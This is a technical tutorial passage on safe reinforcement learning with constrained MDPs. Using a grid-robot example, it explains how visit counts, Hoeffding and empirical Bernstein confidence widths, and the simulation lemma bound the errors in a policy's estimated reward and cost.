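# Visit counts and confidence widths in learning a safe policy from a simulator and an expert

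## What is learned, and what do the simulator and the expert each contribute?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. In the basic problem, the agent aims only to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, a cost, and puts a limit on it. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a wireless system that must limit its radiated power to protect its users' health and a self-driving car that must not brake or accelerate too often. The agent usually starts without knowing how its surroundings respond to its actions, so it has to estimate this from samples, and a way of acting that looks safe according to the estimates may actually break the limit. How far an estimate can be trusted depends mainly on how many samples it is based on.

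### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the environment is in one of S states and the agent picks one of A actions. Action a in state s earns a reward with mean r(s,a), incurs a cost with mean c(s,a), and leads to the next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. Each episode begins in a fixed state and lasts H steps (the horizon). A budget b limits the expected total cost of an episode. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) write this model as a tuple (S, A, H, P, r, c, b).

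A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and these probabilities may differ from step to step. Its value V_r(π) is the expected total reward of an episode in which the agent follows it, and its cost V_c(π) is the expected total cost. The agent's problem is then:

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b.

Much of the literature replaces the fixed horizon H with an endless episode and a discount factor γ below 1, so a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t. Totals then stay below 1/(1−γ), which replaces H as the bound. Papers also differ in their sign conventions. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, minimise a cost where others maximise a reward, while Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, require a second reward to stay at or above b. These conventions are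 equivalent, since replacing c by 1−c and b by H−b turns an upper limit on cost into a lower limit on reward.

The budget limits only the expected cost, which is a weaker guarantee than "safe" suggests. A policy can meet the budget on average and still exceed it in some episodes. Only a budget of zero rules this out, because costs cannot be negative, so nothing can offset a step with a positive cost.

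In this example, a robot can move up, down, left or right on a 5×5 grid, giving 25 states, 4 actions and 100 state-action pairs. It starts in the middle of the left edge, and its goal is the middle of the right edge. Once there, it stays and earns a reward of 1 at every step. The three squares directly between start and goal are hazardous: any action taken there incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.5, so c = 0.5. All other rewards and costs are zero. The horizon is 20, the budget is 1, and the learner's conclusions may fail with probability at most δ = 0.05. Moves sometimes slip, with a probability unknown to the learner, but the calculations below ignore slips.

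The straight route takes 4 moves and leaves 16 steps on the goal, but its expected cost is 1.5. A detour along the row above takes 6 moves and earns a reward of 14 at zero cost. If the robot goes straight with probability 2/3 and otherwise takes the detour, its expected cost is exactly 1 and its expected reward is 15⅓. No policy without a random choice can match that reward within the budget. This is typical of CMDPs. Efroni and colleagues stress that the best policy may have to randomise, so the standard method for unconstrained problems, which works backwards from the last step and picks the single best action in each state, no longer applies.

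### Occupancy

What takes the place of that method is a change of variable. The occupancy q(s,a) of a pair is the number of times that a policy is expected to take action a in state s during an episode, or equivalently the probability of finding the agent at that pair at step h, summed over all H steps. Both totals are sums over the state-action pairs, weighted by occupancy:

V_r(π) = Σ q(s,a) r(s,a) and V_c(π) = Σ q(s,a) c(s,a).

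The proof uses linearity of expectation, which makes V_r(π) the sum of the expected rewards at steps 1 to H. The expected reward at step h is the sum over all pairs (s,a) of r(s,a) times the probability of being at that pair at step h. For each pair, these probabilities add up to q(s,a) over the H steps. The same argument works for the cost.

In the grid, the mixed policy has occupancy 2/3 in each of the three hazardous squares, so its expected cost is 3 × 2/3 × 0.5 = 1. Its occupancy on the goal is 15⅓, which is also its value. Its occupancies across all squares add up to 20, the length of the episode. For the discounted problem, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) scales the occupancies by 1−γ so that they add up to 1, and the weighted sum then equals (1−γ) times the policy's value.

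Value and cost are both linear in q, so the agent can solve a known CMDP by linear programming over occupancies. The constraints are essentially the budget and the requirement that the probability of being in a state at one step equal the total probability of moving into it from the step before. The agent can then recover the policy by setting the probability of each action, in a given state and step, to that action's share of the state's occupancy at that step.

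The transition probabilities P are used only to compute a policy's visit counts, and r and c are used only to weight those counts. A learner with a wrong estimate of c therefore gives the wrong weight to visits that it predicts correctly, whereas an error in P makes it mispredict the visits themselves.

### Visit counts and the empirical model

The learner's knowledge of a pair rests on the visit count N(s,a), the number of samples it has collected so far of action a in state s. From these samples it forms three estimates:

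- r̂(s,a) = (sum of the rewards observed at the pair) / max{1, N(s,a)}
- ĉ(s,a) = (sum of the costs observed at the pair) / max{1, N(s,a)}
- P̂(s′|s,a) = (number of samples that led to s′) / max{1, N(s,a)}

The estimated transition probabilities P̂ and the estimated cost ĉ together make up the empirical model. Suppose the robot has tried to move right from the central square eight times, slipping upwards once and incurring a cost five times. Then P̂ is 7/8 for the square to the right and 1/8 for the one above, and ĉ is 0.625, while the true value is 0.5.

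The max{1, N} avoids division by zero for a pair without samples and makes its estimate 0. This is an awkward default for a cost, since an untried pair appears to have zero cost. The confidence width guards against this mistake. It is the distance from the estimate within which the true value lies with a stated probability. It usually has the form √(log term / 2N) and is largest where the count is smallest. For transitions, the zeros do not form a probability distribution, and Efroni and colleagues instead start with equal probabilities for all next states.

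The papers define counts in slightly different ways. Efroni and colleagues and Bura and colleagues allow the dynamics to change from step to step, so each pair needs a separate count at each step. The grid would then need 2,000 counts instead of 100, but its rules stay the same throughout, so one count per pair is enough. Liu and colleagues update their estimates of the dynamics only when some pair's total count has doubled, and they use only the samples gathered since the previous update, so the N in their widths is smaller than the total number of visits.

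Papers also differ on what needs estimating. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, let the agent see only noisy rewards and costs, and estimate both along with the transitions. Vaswani and colleagues take r and c as known, arguing that learning them is easier than learning the transitions and does not change the leading terms of the sample size. That is reasonable as long as someone measures the cost, since each state-action pair has only one mean cost to estimate, compared with 25 transition probabilities in the grid.

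Once it has estimates and confidence widths, the learner must choose which of the plausible values to plan with. Optimism means planning with the highest rewards and lowest costs that the widths allow, and pessimism means planning with the lowest rewards and highest costs. Bura and colleagues combine the two. They are optimistic about the objective, so that the agent explores what it does not know, and pessimistic about the cost, so that a policy that fits the budget on inflated costs also fits it on the true ones. Optimism about the constraint can also be useful, because the plain empirical model may contain no policy within the budget even though the real CMDP does, as HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning with Safety Constraints*. They therefore search over all the models close to the estimate, a set that contains the true one with high probability.

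### What a simulator permits

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) defines a simulator, or generative model, as an oracle that takes any pair (s,a) and returns an independent sample of the next state. If the learner does not know r and c, the simulator must also return a reward and a cost. The learner chooses which pair to query, so it decides every visit count. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues sample each pair n times before planning. With n = 50, the grid takes 5,000 calls.

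An agent that acts in the world must reach a state before it can try an action there. Over K episodes with a policy π, it can expect K·q(s,a) visits to a pair (s,a). The occupancies that determine a policy's value therefore also determine what the agent learns by following it. For example, a robot that always takes the detour will never learn about the hazardous squares. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) treats the frequency with which the acting policy yields a sample of a given pair as the key quantity in learning online.

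Visiting each of the 12 hazardous pairs 50 times takes the robot 600 visits, with a total expected cost of 300. If every episode must respect the budget of 1, the robot needs at least 300 episodes, or 6,000 steps, to collect the samples that a simulator supplies in 600 harmless calls. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues note that many systems do not allow sampling at will, both because the agent cannot reach some states until it has a policy that leads there and because some states are too dangerous to sample often. A simulator's samples are useful only if they come from the true transition probabilities, which the definition assumes.

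### What an expert contributes

An expert's policy serves quite different purposes in different parts of this literature, and the word "expert" tends to hide this.

In some settings, the learner has a fixed batch of records, each with a state, an action, the next state, a reward and a cost, and cannot gather more. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) works in this setting and allows the records to come from unknown and arbitrary policies, which need not be skilled or safe. The main assumption is about coverage. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) contrasts a strong assumption, that the data cover the state-action distributions of all policies, with a weaker one, that they cover the distribution of a single target policy. Chen and Zhang (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for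 Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, adopt a coefficient for this single-policy coverage, which is a factor in their lower bound on the number of samples.

Good experts can produce poor data for this purpose. If a robot always takes the detour and repeats one action on the goal, its records contain 7 of the 100 pairs, and the other 93 counts never rise above zero. *COptiDICE* (2022) concludes more generally that no offline method can improve on the policy that produced the data if the data show only one action in each state. In its experiments on random CMDPs with four actions, the learned policies improved further when the data included three actions instead of two. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) matches expert data with imitation and uniform coverage with ordinary offline learning, and proposes pessimism for the range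 between.

An expert's policy can also serve as a fallback. An agent that must respect the budget from its first episode starts with every visit count at zero, so it cannot show that any policy is safe. Bura and colleagues and Yu and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows one policy whose expected cost is strictly below b, and that it also knows this expected cost. The agent can run this policy at any time and observe the resulting states, rewards and costs. The policy need not earn much reward; Bura and colleagues call it "inexpert" and add that it does not explore enough to reveal the whole model. The visit counts determine when the agent may switch from the fallback to a better policy. Knowing the policy's exact expected cost is a strong assumption, since in practice someone would have to estimate it from samples too.

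Finally, the expert's behaviour can be evidence about a cost that nobody measures. Inferring this cost function from the behaviour is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). In the version of Yue and colleagues, the learner observes the next state after each action and, in each state it visits, an action that the expert would choose. Its counts are therefore used to estimate the expert's policy as well as the dynamics. Because the learner never observes a cost, it assumes that it knows the reward and that the expert is optimal, meaning that the expert gets as much reward as the constraint permits. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the reward has to be given because many combinations of reward and constraint would account for the same demonstrations.

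Optimality is a much stronger assumption than safety. In the grid, a robot that always takes the detour is an excellent fallback for a budget of 1, since it incurs no cost, but it would mislead a learner that assumed it was optimal. Yue and colleagues prove that if an optimal expert turns down an action that would earn more, its expected cost must already equal the budget. The learner would therefore conclude that the harmless squares of the detour use up the whole budget of 1. With a budget of zero, the detour is optimal and the inference is sound, but it doesn't establish which of the three hazardous squares carry a cost, because a cost on any one of them would be enough to explain the detour.

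## Where does the width √(log term / 2N) come from, and when may it be smaller?

The robot has an estimate ĉ(s,a) for every pair it has tried, and the true cost c(s,a) may lie some way above or below it. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far, using only two facts about the samples: they are independent, and they lie between 0 and 1. If ĉ is the average of N such samples, then for every w > 0

P(|ĉ − c| ≥ w) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nw²).

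The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a short proof, which starts with overestimates. For any positive λ, the sum of the samples exceeds its expectation Nc by at least Nw exactly when exp(λ(sum − Nc)) is at least exp(λNw). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its mean divided by that level. The probability of such an overestimate is therefore at most the mean of exp(λ(sum − Nc)) divided by exp(λNw). Because the samples are independent, this mean is a product of N factors, one per sample, and by Hoeffding's lemma no factor exceeds exp(λ²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(Nλ²/8 − λNw), which is smallest at λ = 4w, where it equals exp(−2Nw²). The same argument covers underestimates, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

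Without independence, the mean no longer splits into a product, and the conclusion can be false. For example, if a faulty simulator returned its first sample on every call, the average of a million calls would be no closer to c than that sample.

To turn the inequality into a width, set the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability, 2·exp(−2Nw²) = δ, and solve for w:

w = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

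For one pair with N = 100 and δ = 0.05, the log term is ln 40, or about 3.69, and the width is about 0.136. The 5% describes the sampling, since c is a fixed number. If someone drew the 100 samples repeatedly, ĉ would differ from c by more than 0.136 in at most 5% of the repetitions.

The width is proportional to the range of the samples. For values between a and b it becomes (b − a)·√(ln(2/δ) / 2N). Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study a CMDP in which even the safety limits are unknown and the agent must estimate them from samples between 0 and H. Their width therefore contains a factor H, and they cap it at H because no error can exceed the range. With the grid's horizon of 20, such a quantity has a width 20 times that of a single-step cost and needs 400 times as many samples to reach the same absolute accuracy.

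### Two hundred estimates at once

A planner compares many estimates and prefers pairs with low estimated costs, some of which are low only by luck. Suppose a simulator supplies ten samples of each of the 12 hazardous pairs, where c = 0.5. The chance that a pair named in advance shows two costs or fewer is 5.5%, but the chance that at least one of the 12 does so is 49%, and the planner will prefer that pair. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* describes the same problem in choosing between trained classifiers. Each classifier's score is unbiased on its own, but the selected classifier's score is optimistically biased because the same data were used to select and score it.

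The remedy is to make all the widths hold together. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several failures happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The grid has 100 pairs with a mean reward and a mean cost each, so there are 200 means, and each may fail with probability 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The log term is then

ln(2 × 200 / 0.05) = ln 8,000 ≈ 8.99,

and the widths are 0.67 at N = 10, 0.21 at N = 100, 0.067 at N = 1,000 and 0.021 at N = 10,000. The union bound does not require the failures to be independent. This is convenient here, because the reward and the cost of a pair come from the same visits.

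Covering 200 means instead of one raises the width at N = 100 only from 0.136 to 0.21. Ten times as many pairs would raise it to 0.24, and so would a failure probability ten times smaller. The number of means enters only through its logarithm because Hoeffding's bound falls exponentially as Nw² grows, where w is the width. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, limits the probability of an error of at least w to 1/(4Nw²). Its width at a failure probability of 0.00025 is therefore √(1,000/N), which is 3.2 at N = 100 and useless for a quantity between 0 and 1.

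The log terms in the literature differ less in value than their contents suggest. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues use the width √(ln(4/δ_P) / 2n) for each transition probability, where n is the number of samples per pair and δ_P is δ divided by 12(m + 2)S²AH for a problem with m constraints. On the grid, with one constraint, the divisor is 1.8 million, so the log term is 18.8, about twice the 8.99 above, and the width is 45% larger. In the safe-learning algorithm of Yu and colleagues, the width for rewards and costs is √(ln(HSAK/δ) / N) over K episodes. The denominator has no 2 because their noise may push an observed cost outside the interval from 0 to 1. Their assumption replaces the exp(λ²/8) in Hoeffding's lemma with exp(λ²/4), so the proof above ends at exp(−Nw²).

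### The price of a narrower width

Solving the same equation for N gives the number of visits that a desired width requires:

N = log term / (2w²).

For a width of 0.05 on all 200 means, N is 8.99/0.005, or about 1,800 visits to each pair. Halving the width to 0.025 takes four times as many, about 7,200, and a width of 0.01 takes about 45,000.

Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) find the same inverse-square dependence in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Their agent must keep the cost of each action below a limit, and it knows one safe action in each state. If it doesn't know the cost of that action, it must first repeat the action until it has a cautious estimate of the gap between the cost and the limit. They show that this takes between 16·ln K/gap² and 64·ln K/gap² repetitions, where K is the number of episodes. With 100,000 episodes, a gap of 0.5 takes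 between about 740 and 2,950 repetitions, and a gap of 0.1 takes between about 18,400 and 73,700. So an agent can learn the cost of its safe action instead of being told it, but it needs many more repetitions when that cost is close to the limit.

The exponent can also grow when a proof requires very accurate estimates. Bossens and Bishop (2021), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)*, call a state known once the agent has tried every action there often enough. To keep the error in a policy's value and cost within ε, their proof requires the error in each estimate to be of the order of ε². The visits needed for this accuracy grow as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies them by 16. This many visits suffice in the worst case, but later analyses of CMDPs require only on the order of 1/ε².

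### Counts that depend on what happened

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that N is fixed in advance, as it is when a learner draws 450 samples of every pair from a simulator. But when a robot acts in the world, N isn't fixed, because how often the robot returns to a pair depends on what happened on earlier visits.

Suppose the robot tries a hazardous action until it first incurs a cost, up to three times. With probability 1/2, the first attempt incurs a cost and ĉ is 1. With probability 1/4, the first cost comes at the second attempt and ĉ is 1/2. With probability 1/8, it comes at the third and ĉ is 1/3, and with probability 1/8 there is no cost and ĉ is 0. The estimate averages 2/3, although the true cost is 1/2 and every attempt is a fair sample. The robot stops after one attempt only if that attempt incurs a cost, so the estimate is always 1 when N = 1, and the inequality for a single sample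 does not apply.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual way around this problem. The argument treats the samples for each pair as an endless sequence, drawn independently before the first episode, and the nth visit reveals the nth sample. The robot's history affects when it sees the next sample but not that sample's value. For every fixed n, the average of the first n samples obeys the ordinary inequality. If the widths hold for all n at once, they also hold for whatever count the robot ends up with.

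A union bound over the possible counts achieves this. In 1,000 episodes of 20 steps, the robot can visit a pair at most 20,000 times, so there are 200 × 20,000 events to cover. The log term becomes ln(1.6 × 10⁸) ≈ 18.9, and the width at 100 visits grows from 0.21 to 0.31.

When there is no upper limit on the count, the failure probability can be spread unevenly. Give count n a share of δ/(2n²) instead of an equal one. The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, or about 1.64, so the shares add up to less than δ. On the grid, the width is then

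w = √(ln(16,000·N²) / 2N).

This is how a count can appear in the numerator as well as the denominator, as in the widths used in ICRL. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) spreads its failure probability over time steps in the same proportion, 1/t². A higher power of t only multiplies the logarithm by a constant. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Periodic MDP* (2022), for example, has t⁷ inside the logarithm, and ln t⁷ = 7 ln t.

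On the grid, the width still shrinks with more visits despite the N² in the numerator. The squared width is ln(cN²)/(2N), where c now stands for the constant inside the logarithm. Its derivative with respect to N is (2 − ln(cN²)) / (2N²), which is negative whenever ln(cN²) exceeds 2. At the first visit this requires c to be above e², about 7.4. On the grid c is 16,000, so the width falls from the first visit onwards. It falls more slowly than before, and a width of 0.05 now takes about 5,400 visits instead of 1,800.

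More careful proofs remove much of the extra width. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) groups the counts into blocks that double in length and uses a single inequality to bound the largest deviation in each block. The failure probability then has to be divided only among the blocks. There are about log₂ N blocks up to count N, so N enters the log term only as log log N. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) quotes a Hoeffding bound of this type with explicit constants. Applied to the 200 means, it gives a width of 0.030 at N = 10,000, compared with 0.037 for the N² formula and 0.021 for a count fixed in advance. At N = 10, its larger constants make it wider than the N² formula.

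A learner that uses a simulator may still need this correction. If it keeps sampling a pair until its estimate looks good enough, the outcomes determine the count, as they do for the robot.

### Rare costs

Hoeffding's width is the same for a cost that occurs half the time and for one that never occurs. In effect it assumes the largest variance that a quantity between 0 and 1 can have, which is 1/4. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, complain that this leaves a "uniformly blurred view" of the things being compared. An older result, Bennett's inequality, takes the variance V into account. With probability at least 1 − δ,

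c − ĉ ≤ √(2V·ln(1/δ) / N) + ln(1/δ) / (3N).

For large N this is about 2√V times Hoeffding's width, so the gain is large when V is small. But a learner that doesn't know the mean rarely knows the variance. Maurer and Pontil therefore replace V by the sample variance V_N. They prove that the square root of V exceeds that of V_N by more than √(2·ln(1/δ) / (N − 1)) with probability at most δ. Putting this into Bennett's inequality, and splitting δ between the two statements, gives their empirical Bernstein bound:

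c − ĉ ≤ √(2V_N·ln(2/δ) / N) + 7·ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)).

The constant 7/3 is the sum of 1/3 from Bennett's inequality and 2 from the error in the variance. If the sample variance is zero, only the last term remains, which shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N.

When a pair has never incurred a cost, there is an even simpler argument. Let p be the probability that a visit incurs any cost. The probability that N visits all pass without one is (1 − p)^N. If this is smaller than δ, the learner can reject that value of p. What remains is

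p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/δ) / N,

and since no single cost exceeds 1, the mean cost is at most p as well. With δ = 0.05 for a single pair, this is the statistician's rule of three: after N trials without an accident, the accident probability is at most about 3/N.

Suppose that a pair on the grid has 450 visits and no cost so far, and that the bound on each of the 200 means again has a failure probability of 0.00025. Hoeffding's width is 0.10, or 0.096 in the one-sided version. The empirical Bernstein bound gives about 0.047, and the exact bound about 0.018.

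These differences can determine which policies the robot may use. The detour never incurs a cost, but a pessimistic planner adds the width to the estimated cost at each of the 20 steps. Even with perfect knowledge of the transitions and 450 visits to every pair on the route, a planner using Hoeffding's width would put the detour's cost at 2.0, twice the budget, and reject a harmless policy. It would put the cost at 0.93 with the empirical Bernstein bound and 0.37 with the exact bound, so it would accept the detour with either.

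The difference matters most for rare accidents. If an action causes an accident of cost 1 once in a thousand times, there is a 64% chance that 450 visits pass without an accident, so such a record is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. To show that the risk is at most p = 1/1000, a learner that sees no accidents needs about 8,300 visits with the exact bound, 21,000 with the empirical Bernstein bound, and 4.5 million with Hoeffding's. The first two numbers are proportional to 1/p and the last to 1/p².

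The exact bound also holds for random counts without any correction. It can only be wrong once the run of visits without a cost is so long that its probability has fallen below δ. The probability of ever reaching that length is therefore below δ, no matter when the robot stops afterwards. The exact bound no longer applies after the first cost, but the empirical Bernstein bound does. With 10 accidents in 10,000 visits, the empirical Bernstein bound gives a width of 0.0034, compared with 0.021 for Hoeffding's.

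The empirical Bernstein width is no improvement for costs that occur often. In the hazardous squares, the variance of the cost is 1/4, and at N = 450 the empirical Bernstein width is about 0.147, larger than Hoeffding's 0.100. A learner can compute both widths and use the smaller, as long as it splits the failure probability between them. That doubles the number inside the logarithm and raises Hoeffding's width from 0.100 to 0.104. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) gives intervals that hold for all counts at once and, in most versions, also adapt to the variance.

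HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues take the smaller of two widths for every transition probability, but their Bernstein-type width ends in 2·ln(4/δ_P) / (3n), with 2/3 where Maurer and Pontil have 7/3. The constant 2/3 is for a known variance. For a next state that has not occurred in 450 samples, their width on the grid is 0.028, but the exact argument, at the same failure probability δ_P, can only exclude probabilities above 0.038. Their width is therefore too narrow for transitions rare enough to have gone unobserved, which is a serious error if one of them leads to a dangerous state. A larger constant would fix this and should leave the form of their results unchanged. Yu and colleagues, who also build on Maurer and Pontil, use 14/3.

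### Why 1/√N is the best possible in general

No analysis of the samples can make the width shrink faster than 1/√N for every possible mean. Suppose that each sample is 0 or 1 and that the mean is either 1/2 or 1/2 + Δ. A learner has to decide which, with probability of error at most δ in either case. If it had a width below Δ/2, it could pick whichever value was closer to the estimate. So a width that narrow needs at least as many samples as the decision does.

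The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence a sample from one distribution provides, on average, against another. For two distributions on 0 and 1 with means p and q it is

kl(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The evidence from independent samples adds up, so N samples provide N·kl(1/2‖1/2 + Δ). Reducing the samples to a verdict cannot create further evidence. The learner reaches the verdict "higher mean" with probability at most δ when the mean is 1/2, and with probability at least 1 − δ when it is 1/2 + Δ. The divergence between these verdicts is at least kl(δ‖1 − δ) = (1 − 2δ)·ln((1 − δ)/δ), or roughly ln(1/δ) for small δ. The evidence per sample is −½·ln(1 − 4Δ²), or about 2Δ². Hence

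N ≥ kl(δ‖1 − δ) / kl(1/2‖1/2 + Δ) ≈ ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²).

In the grid, the policy that goes straight with probability 2/3 uses the whole budget if the hazardous squares all cost 0.5, and exceeds it by 0.1 if they all cost 0.55. To tell 0.5 from 0.55 at a single pair with 95% reliability, a learner needs about 600 samples by the approximate formula and at least 528 by the exact inequality. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the right decision with about 2,400 samples. The factor of 4 between 600 and 2,400 leaves some room for better constants, but both numbers grow as 1/Δ².

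The argument also shows why a clean record is an exception. If the two candidate means are 0 and Δ, each sample from the first provides evidence of −ln(1 − Δ), or about Δ, against the second. The learner then needs about ln(1/δ)/Δ samples, as the zero-cost bound does. Means close to 0 or 1 take fewer samples to estimate than means in the middle, and only a width that has to cover the middle must scale as 1/√N.

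### The width of a transition distribution

Each pair also has a distribution over next states. The usual measure of its error is the L1 distance, the sum over all next states s′ of |P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)|. It ranges from 0 to 2. An inequality due to Weissman and colleagues, which *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) restates, limits it:

P(‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≥ w) ≤ (2^S − 2)·exp(−Nw²/2).

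This is again Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound. The L1 distance is exactly twice the largest amount by which P̂ overstates the probability of landing in some set of states. There are 2^S sets of states, and the empty set and the full set cannot be wrong. For each of the others, Hoeffding's one-sided inequality limits the probability of an overstatement of w/2 or more to exp(−2N(w/2)²), which is exp(−Nw²/2). Setting the total equal to δ gives

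w = √(2·ln((2^S − 2)/δ) / N).

The width grows with √S because ln 2^S is S·ln 2. On the grid, with S = 25 and a total failure probability of 0.05 over the 100 pairs, the log term is 24.9, of which 17.3 comes from the number of sets. At N = 100 the width is 0.71. The width is larger still in an environment whose rules change periodically. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Periodic MDP* treats each combination of a state and a phase of the cycle as a separate state, which multiplies S by the number of phases.

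Often only a few next states are possible, and then S needs to count only those. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023), each state has at most three successors, so 2^S − 2 shrinks to 6 however many states there are. *Online Scheduling for Throughput Maximization of Time-varying Markovian Channels with Unknown Statistics* (2026) makes the same reduction for a radio channel. With two successors, the L1 distance is twice the error in either probability, and the inequality gives exactly Hoeffding's interval, as *What Are the Odds?* (2024) points out. A robot that moves or slips by at most one square has five possible next states, including the one it is in. Counting only these five lowers the width at N = 100 from 0.71 to 0.47, but the learner must know beforehand that longer jumps are impossible, because their absence from the samples does not prove it.

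The table gives the widths for the grid. Each column has its own total failure probability of 0.05. The columns for pairs without a cost give upper bounds on the mean cost.

| Visits N | Mean, N fixed in advance | Mean, all N at once | No cost seen, empirical Bernstein | No cost seen, exact | Transitions, 25 next states | Transitions, 5 next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.85 | above 1 | 0.56 | above 2 | 1.48 |
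| 100 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.080 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 450 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.067 | 0.11 | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.0021 | 0.00083 | 0.071 | 0.047 |

An entry above 1 for a mean, or above 2 for a distribution, excludes nothing. A pair without any visits is in the same position. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* gives it a width of 2 around the uniform distribution, which admits every distribution there is. Bossens and Bishop put such L1 sets around the estimated transitions of states that the agent has rarely visited, and they require the policy that leads the agent back to familiar states to stay within its budget for every distribution in the set. The fewer the visits, the more possibilities this policy has to allow for. (With continuous states, where exact repeats are rare,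 kernel-based widths pool nearby samples instead of counting visits.)

Each next state can have its own width instead of sharing a single L1 width. Yu and colleagues use empirical Bernstein widths, so a next state with a small estimated probability gets a narrow interval. In the worst case, where all next states are about equally likely, these widths again add up to a multiple of √S. When nearly all the probability is on one or two next states, as for a robot that seldom slips, the sum is much smaller once N is large.

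Reaching an L1 width of 0.05 takes about 20,000 visits per pair with 25 possible next states and 8,800 with five, compared with 1,800 for the rewards and costs. But the L1 width bounds the errors in the probabilities of all sets of next states at once, and a policy's reward and cost may depend on only a few of those sets.

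## How do errors in single state-action pairs add up to an error in a policy's reward and cost?

The budget applies to the cost of a whole episode, but the confidence widths so far apply to single state-action pairs. An identity called the simulation lemma links the two. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to express the error in a policy's value in terms of visit counts, according to Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

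### The value-difference identity

Fix a policy π and let V_h(s) be the expected cost from step h to the end of the episode if the agent is in state s at step h. Let V̂_h(s) be the same quantity in the empirical model. Write PV for the mean of V at the next state, so that each action contributes c + PV_{h+1} to the true cost and ĉ + P̂V̂_{h+1} to the estimated one. Adding and subtracting P̂V_{h+1} splits the difference into three terms:

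(ĉ − c) + (P̂ − P)V_{h+1} + P̂(V̂_{h+1} − V_{h+1}).

The first two are errors made at this step. The third is the original difference one step later, averaged over the states to which the empirical model sends the agent. It splits in the same way, and so on until the episode ends and nothing is left over. The total is

V̂_c(π) − V_c(π) = Σ_h Ê[(ĉ − c)(s_h,a_h) + (P̂ − P)V_{h+1}(s_h,a_h)],

where Ê averages over episodes in the empirical model. The identity is exact, and it holds for rewards with r in place of c. It also has a mirror image, which pairs visits in the true environment with the estimated values V̂.

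Suppose that three of the detour's moves on the grid start directly above a hazardous square, and each has a 5% chance of slipping down into it. With ten samples of each move, there is a 21% chance that the learner sees no slips. Its model then predicts zero cost for the detour. At each of the three squares, P̂ is 0.05 too low for the hazardous square and 0.05 too high for the intended one. A slip adds 0.5 to the cost, because the robot has to take one action in the hazardous square to climb back up, and it then faces the same risk again. The two squares therefore differ by 0.526 in V, and the transition part of the error is −3 × 0.05 × 0.526, or −0.079. The costs themselves contribute no error here, so the detour's true cost is 0.079. Each slip also wastes two moves, so by the same calculation the learner overestimates the reward by 0.32.

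### When the transitions are known

A learner that knows P has no transition error, and its model predicts the visits correctly. The identity then reduces to

V̂_c(π) − V_c(π) = Σ q(s,a)(ĉ(s,a) − c(s,a)).

If no estimate is off by more than w, the total error is at most H·w, because the occupancies add up to H. The widths hold for all pairs simultaneously, so the bound covers every policy, including one the learner picks after seeing the estimates.

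To reach a total error of ε, the learner needs a width of w = ε/H, which takes H² × log term / (2ε²) visits to each pair. On the grid, a total error of 1 out of a possible 20 requires w = 0.05, or about 1,800 visits per pair and 180,000 simulator calls. An error of 1 is 5% of the largest possible total reward, but it is as large as the whole cost budget. Limiting the cost error to 0.1 requires a width of 0.005, which takes 18 million calls.

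### The transition part for a fixed value function

The transition part looks harder, since each pair has 25 transition probabilities. But the identity contains them only through (P̂ − P)V, and P̂V is just the average of V over the next states that the learner observed. If the policy was chosen before the data, V is a fixed function. Its values at the sampled next states are then independent numbers between 0 and the range R of V, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the width

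R·√(log term / 2N).

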